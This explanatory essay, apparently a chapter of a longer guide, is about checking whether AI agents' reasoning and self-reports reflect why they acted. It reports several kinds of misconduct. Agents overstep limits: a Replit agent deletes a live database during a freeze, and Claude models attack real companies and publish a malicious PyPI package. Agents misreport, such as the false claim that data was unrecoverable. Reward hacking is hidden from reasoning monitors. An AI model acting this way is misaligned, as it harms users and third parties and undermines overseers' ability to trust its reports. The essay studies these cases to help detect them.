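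*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* overstates its case in the title. Forcing a model to answer early shows what it would have said if interrupted, not that it had finished deciding. If you add up a bill twice and get the same total, the second attempt changed nothing, but it could have corrected a mistake. Datta and colleagues found that stopping Qwen3-4B early could save about 500 tokens per question while lowering accuracy by up to 2%. Most of the later reasoning, though not all, was unnecessary for getting the answer right.

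### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Even when the reasoning affects an answer, it may leave out other influences. To test this, researchers add a hint to a question and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the hint mattered, and they can check whether the reasoning mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, they showed models solved multiple-choice questions with the options reordered so that the correct answer was always A. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 became more likely to choose A on the next question, even when it was wrong. In their written reasoning, the models justified A on other grounds and almost never mentioned the pattern.

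Those models reasoned in writing only because the prompt told them to. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports tests that gave hints to models trained to reason before answering. One hint was a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The rate was below 20% for many kinds of hint.

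The models mentioned hints less often on the harder of two sets of questions. Reasoning can still be most informative on tasks that require it, because a model may need several written steps to answer a hard science question but needs none to copy an answer from a hint. How informative the reasoning is depends on whether the model needed to write to reach its answer the way it actually did.

Models can also have biases that nobody planted. Cox and colleagues describe work by Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), who asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models favoured "yes" or "no" regardless of the order, and their reasoning justified the answer each time. Each argument might look reasonable on its own, so the bias is visible only when the two answers are compared.

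An omission doesn't show that the model was hiding anything. The shoppers who chose the right-hand stockings never mentioned position because they didn't know it had mattered. But a question about a specific influence can reveal what the reasoning omits. After training, Qwen3-8B usually gave correct answers about how its response would have changed without the hint. For such influences, a specific question afterwards may reveal more than the reasoning written beforehand, though none of the studies discussed here compares the two on the same decisions.

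Some newer models may be better able to leave things out of their written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of short posts, cites CoTControl, a benchmark that measures how well models can control their chains of thought. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A high score shows that a model could shape its reasoning to suit a reader, but doesn't show that it normally does.

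### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can unintentionally teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case involving reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training through a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Google penalised such shortcuts, but in one small training run the penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was not part of any released model, so the results are not about Gemini 4 Argon itself.

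During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that typically indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by how often it wrote about hacking would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had increased.

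If the features of the solutions are a good measure of the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading system, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but not that it caused the increase in hacking, which may have had other causes.

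At the end of training, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks, so reading it remained a useful way to find them. But it became much less useful for ruling them out. Assuming a model never mentions hacking when it hasn't hacked, finding no mention of a hack lowered the odds of one by a factor of about 9 (1 ÷ 0.112) at the start of training, but by a factor of only 2.7 (1 ÷ 0.364) at the end.

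In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) use this run to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy removes one reason for a model to leave things out of its reasoning, but the model may still do so. In the 2025 study, Anthropic also trained models on questions where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and the grading system rewarded them for choosing it. The models learned to use the hint almost every time. In most of these set-ups, their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time, though there was no penalty for mentioning it. As with the other hints, the models could use it without working anything out in writing.

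### When to give written reasoning more weight

Written reasoning is therefore most informative about the parts of a decision that the model could not have reached without writing. Suppose the agent compares the two settings files line by line in its reasoning, finds one difference, checks which value the project uses and only then calls the other file redundant. It would be hard to reach that conclusion without most of these steps, so they probably helped to produce the deletion. If the agent writes only that the file "looks like an outdated duplicate", the deletion could equally have come from a habit of deleting files with "old" in the name.

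Even detailed reasoning can leave out what prompted it. The agent may have compared the files only because the name had already inclined it towards deleting one. The programmer would then have a reliable account of how the agent checked the file, but not of why it chose that file to check.

How far the programmer can trust the reasoning also depends on how the developer trained the model. If training rewarded careful-looking reasoning or penalised mentions of shortcuts, then reasoning that looks careful and mentions no shortcuts is weaker evidence that the model worked carefully and took none. The programmer can't tell from the reasoning whether the model was trained this way, and has to rely on what the developer discloses.

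If the agent gives the same reason when asked later, this adds little evidence, because the agent may have reread its earlier text. If the two accounts differ, the earlier one is usually better evidence, because it at least existed when the agent chose the command and could have influenced the choice.

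## How can an AI's account of its action be checked?

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with an AI agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted a live database, despite a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes to live systems. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion affected data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to Tom's Hardware, when Lemkin pressed the agent, it admitted that it "panicked" and "ran database commands without permission". It also told him that he couldn't get the data back.

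| What the agent claimed | What could check it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| It deleted live data | The database and the command log | Replit's chief executive confirmed it |
| It had no permission | The log and Lemkin's instructions | Lemkin also said there was a freeze |
| A rollback would not restore the data | Trying a rollback | The rollback worked |
| It panicked when queries returned nothing | The log could show the empty results, but not the panic | Only the agent said so |

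The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback as undoing database changes. The passage mentions only the development environment, which left some doubt about whether a rollback would also work on a live database. Lemkin settled the question by trying a rollback, and LatestLY reproduces his post reporting that it worked.

The agent's claim that it panicked is harder to test. Engineers who wipe a database often say that they panicked, so a model that learned from human writing might well give that explanation whatever had happened. The agent may have had some internal state that made it act hastily after an unexpected result, and "panic" might be a fair name for it, but neither Lemkin's posts nor Replit's statement could show that.

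### An explanation that Anthropic withdrew

A year later, Anthropic relied on Claude models' own account of their beliefs to explain why the models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Anthropic first wrote that Claude had acted under a "false belief" that everything it could reach was part of the exercise (quoted in Willison, 2026). In September 2026, after a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

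The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. To reach its target, it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked a password or key, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly called all this a simulation. Anthropic tested that account in several ways, and the results help show what each kind of check can reveal.

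### Start with the log

The easiest check is to compare the agent's account with a log. This can confirm or refute claims about what the agent did, in what order, and what it had seen by then. Mythos 5's log showed it looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, something Anthropic considers an unlikely part of a hacking exercise. The log also showed that the model had noticed signs of the real internet. At one point it wrote that the protection on PyPI's sign-up page "smells like the REAL internet", and one step later it decided it was probably in a simulation.

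A record kept by someone else is better still. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder incidents, including some in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police found the tip in the website's own records, so they could confirm it without relying on the model's account.

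Those records don't show why Claude sent the tip. Anthropic describes most of the incidents in its report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. The term describes a pattern of behaviour and doesn't specify what the model represented when it acted.

Investigators can't find a planted command in a log of only the agent's turns. The agent may also no longer have access to everything in the log, because the software may replace the older part of a very long transcript with a summary. After one replacement, the share of Mythos 5's answers that acknowledged possible effects on the real world rose from almost zero to about 40%. Investigators therefore need the full log and a note of which parts the agent could still read when they questioned it.

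### Ask openly, and ask more than once

The next step is to ask the agent why it acted, in words that don't suggest a reason. "What led to the deletion?" is better than "Did you panic?", which suggests one. Each question is best asked in a separate copy of the conversation, so that it can't influence the answer to the next.

Anthropic found that its models often answered "What's going on?" differently from "Are you connected to the real internet?" Answers also varied with the supposed audience. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question was presented as a private note that its operators wouldn't read.

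Pointed questions can come later, but their answers are harder to interpret. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. When the researchers asked whether it had authorization, it said yes 75% of the time. They then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, and the model always conceded that it did not. The follow-up may have made the model notice a gap in its reasoning, or may have pushed it to agree, as Wu's users pushed models into abandoning their choices. Either way, the concession does not show what the model had assumed when it attacked.

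The investigator should then ask many fresh copies of the conversation the same open question. If the action had one main reason, the share of copies that are right can be no larger than the share giving the most common answer, as with the secret number. Mythos 5 did badly on a related test. When it admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of the chance that the target was real from 5% to at most 2% without new evidence. When two answers contradict each other, at least one must misreport what the model believed.

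Agreement between the copies proves much less. They read the same transcript and have the same training, so they may all come up with the same plausible story.

### Ask a model that wasn't there

The investigator can also give the transcript to a different model and ask it to explain the action. If both models give the same reason, that reason may well be right, but the agent has told the investigator nothing that another reader of the transcript couldn't. The same problem arose with Nisbett and Wilson's observers, who gave much the same answers as the people who had read the job applicant's file.

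The investigator could test whether the agent's explanation adds anything to the transcript by having the outside model predict what the agent will do in altered versions of the task. One copy of the model would see only the transcript, and a fresh copy would also see the explanation. If the second copy's predictions are no better, the explanation is probably worth little as evidence. Even if they are better, the explanation may only have drawn attention to something in the transcript that the first copy overlooked.

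An agent's reasoning can mislead an outside model. Anthropic tested AI monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's reasoning, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that everything was simulated. It is therefore worth showing the outside model the transcript without the reasoning.

Anthropic ran a similar check by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. The model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way in its original reasoning. So it could recognise the evidence, but it read the same evidence differently in the middle of the task.

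When the researchers asked whether the reasoning in the transcript was biased, Mythos 5 admitted bias about 23% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 nearly always did. But the two newer models admitted bias at almost the same rate in all three transcripts, so they may just be more likely to agree with a criticism.

### Change the stated reason and rerun

An investigator who can rerun the agent but can't see its activations can learn the most by changing the thing the agent gave as its reason. The investigator restarts the agent from before the decision many times, with and without the change. If the reason mattered, the agent should take the action less often when the reason is removed.

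Mythos 5's stated reason largely failed this test. Just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, Anthropic added evidence that the system it was dealing with was real. In about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, the model then wrote that the target might be real, yet it went on acting outside its sandbox in about 45% of reruns with or without the added evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the planned route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns. The belief that this was a simulation therefore mattered, but the model apparently didn't need to be confident of it to carry on.

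Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch when they studied a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). In simulated versions of the incident, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

Opus 4.7's account matched its behavior better. It had written that its target was real but part of the exercise. If so, more evidence that the target was real shouldn't have stopped it, but signs that it lacked permission should have. In unmodified reruns, it acted against the company's site 69% of the time. The rate was 67% with a registration record showing a long-established business, 23% with a banner stating that access was not permitted, and zero with a firm note from the operator. These results show that the model responds to a ban, but not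 that it had considered permission beforehand. In the reruns, it mentioned ownership or authorization in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

Sometimes a reason passes the test and still explains little. A third Claude model broke off its attack after writing that it had recognised a real company. When Anthropic reran it from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, and never when the company looked fictional. Recognising the company probably mattered, but the same evidence usually did not stop the model.

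Rerunning a model on edited input can mislead. The same input can produce different outputs, as Herrewijnen and colleagues stress, so a single rerun is inconclusive. They also warn that edited text can contain artificial patterns that a model picks up. One precaution is to include a control edit that shouldn't matter, such as a new phone number, and see how much the output changes.

The result of a rerun also depends on where it starts. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it, immediately before its next action, which systems were in scope, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A rerun that starts after an agent has committed to a course of action may mostly measure the agent's tendency to keep going.

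### A supplier rejected for late delivery

Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent rejects a supplier and gives late delivery as its reason. The supplier is also expensive. An investigator runs the agent 200 times on each of three versions of the supplier's file, starting each run before the agent has written any reasoning. The numbers here are invented.

| Version of the file | Rejections in 200 runs | Rate |
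|---|---|---|
| Original | 180 | 90% |
| Delivery record repaired, price unchanged | 168 | 84% |
| Price lowered, delivery record unchanged | 60 | 30% |

Repairing the delivery record lowers the rejection rate by 6 percentage points. Chance alone would produce some difference between two sets of 200 runs. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 200 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 200) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from roughly −1 to 13 points. The late deliveries may therefore have had a small effect or none at all. The same calculation for the price gives a fall of 60 points, with an interval from 52 to 68.

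The investigator can also estimate how often each factor was decisive. If repairing the record never causes a new rejection, the late deliveries were decisive in about 7% of rejections (6 of every 90), or about 14% at the top of the interval. On the same assumption, the price was decisive in about 67%.

"Late delivery" therefore does not faithfully explain why the agent usually rejects this supplier, and it probably doesn't explain this rejection either. The investigator can't be certain about the single case, because it could have been one of the few in which the record changed the decision. More runs would narrow the range of plausible effects. With about 490 runs of each version, the investigator would have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of 6 points.

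Even when a clean delivery record completely removes the agent's stated reason, the agent still rejects the supplier 84% of the time. This is evidence against the stated reason even if the price cut was a bigger change than the repair, though a difference in size would affect the comparison between the two.

A better objection is that late deliveries might matter only when the price is acceptable. To check, the investigator could repair the delivery record and lower the price together. If the rejection rate then fell to 5%, compared with 30% when only the price was lowered, late deliveries would account for 25 percentage points of the rejection rate among cheap suppliers. The agent would have named a factor that does affect its decisions, as models often did in the studies of stated and real weights, but that factor would not have decided this case.

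### Look at the activations, where possible

A model's developer may be able to compare the model's account of an action with its activations. Anthropic did this with a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in a paragraph of prose. Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, though nothing in the surrounding text did.

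This could mean that the model had doubts it didn't write down. But the tool can confabulate too, so it isn't a reliable check on the model's account. Anthropic also used a simpler method, which measures how closely the activations resemble those that usually come before a given word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored high at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text. Both results are consistent with unwritten doubts, but Anthropic calls them inconclusive on their own.

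A description of the activations may also just restate what the model is writing. In 103 of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions, the tool repeatedly produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". The model was writing an argument that its actions were harmless, so those phrases would fit even if it believed the argument. Changing the relevant activations and rerunning the model would give stronger evidence, for the same reason that changing the supplier's file does.

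Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Researchers may understand these accounts better than they understand activations, but that doesn't make the accounts more accurate. Anthropic's own retraction is a reason to be more cautious about them.

### Did the agent issue the command at all?

If someone else could have inserted text into the agent's turn, the investigator also has to ask whether the deletion was the agent's own action. The investigator could settle this with a system outside the agent that records where each message came from. Without one, the investigator may have to rely on the agent's answer, and can calculate how much evidence that answer provides.

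Suppose the investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that someone planted the command. Assume that the agent disowns 35% of planted text and never disowns its own, the best rates for Claude Opus 4.5 in the main prefill tests. It therefore accepts 65% of planted text and all of its own. If it accepts the command, the probability that someone planted it is

0.5 × 0.65 / (0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.39

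When the agent says "yes, I did that," the suspicion falls only from 50% to 39%. It would fall only to 48% at the low end of Opus 4.5's range, where the model disowned 9% of planted text.

A denial is much stronger evidence. If the agent never disowned its own text, a denial would prove that someone else wrote the command, but no finite test can show that it never does. If the agent disowns its own text 1% of the time, a denial raises the probability that the command was planted from 50% to about 97%, or from 5% to about 65%.

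These rates may not apply to the programmer's agent. Wang and colleagues obtained them with questions on which the model had a settled preference, and the agent may have no preference about the file. Models also became worse at telling planted text from their own when the question no longer mentioned prefill attacks. A careful forger could lower the detection rate further, because the model disowned planted text less often when that text imitated examples of the model's own answers.

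In other settings, the detection rate looks higher but is less informative. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of planted transcripts in which the assistant had behaved badly. But the researchers had no transcripts of Opus 4.5 actually behaving badly in that way, so they couldn't tell how often it would also have disowned its own misconduct.

The strength of a model's denial depends on how often it disowns its own work and how often it disowns other models' work. Suppose a model disowns 80% of its own work, as Opus 4.6 did with its software fixes, and 95% of other models' work. If there were a 50% chance that another model had done a piece of work, a denial would raise that chance to only 54%.

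The programmer could measure the rates for their own agent by inserting commands into copies of some past transcripts, leaving others unchanged, and asking the agent about both. If the agent never denies its own commands in about 300 unchanged transcripts, the programmer can be 95% confident that it does so less than 1% of the time.
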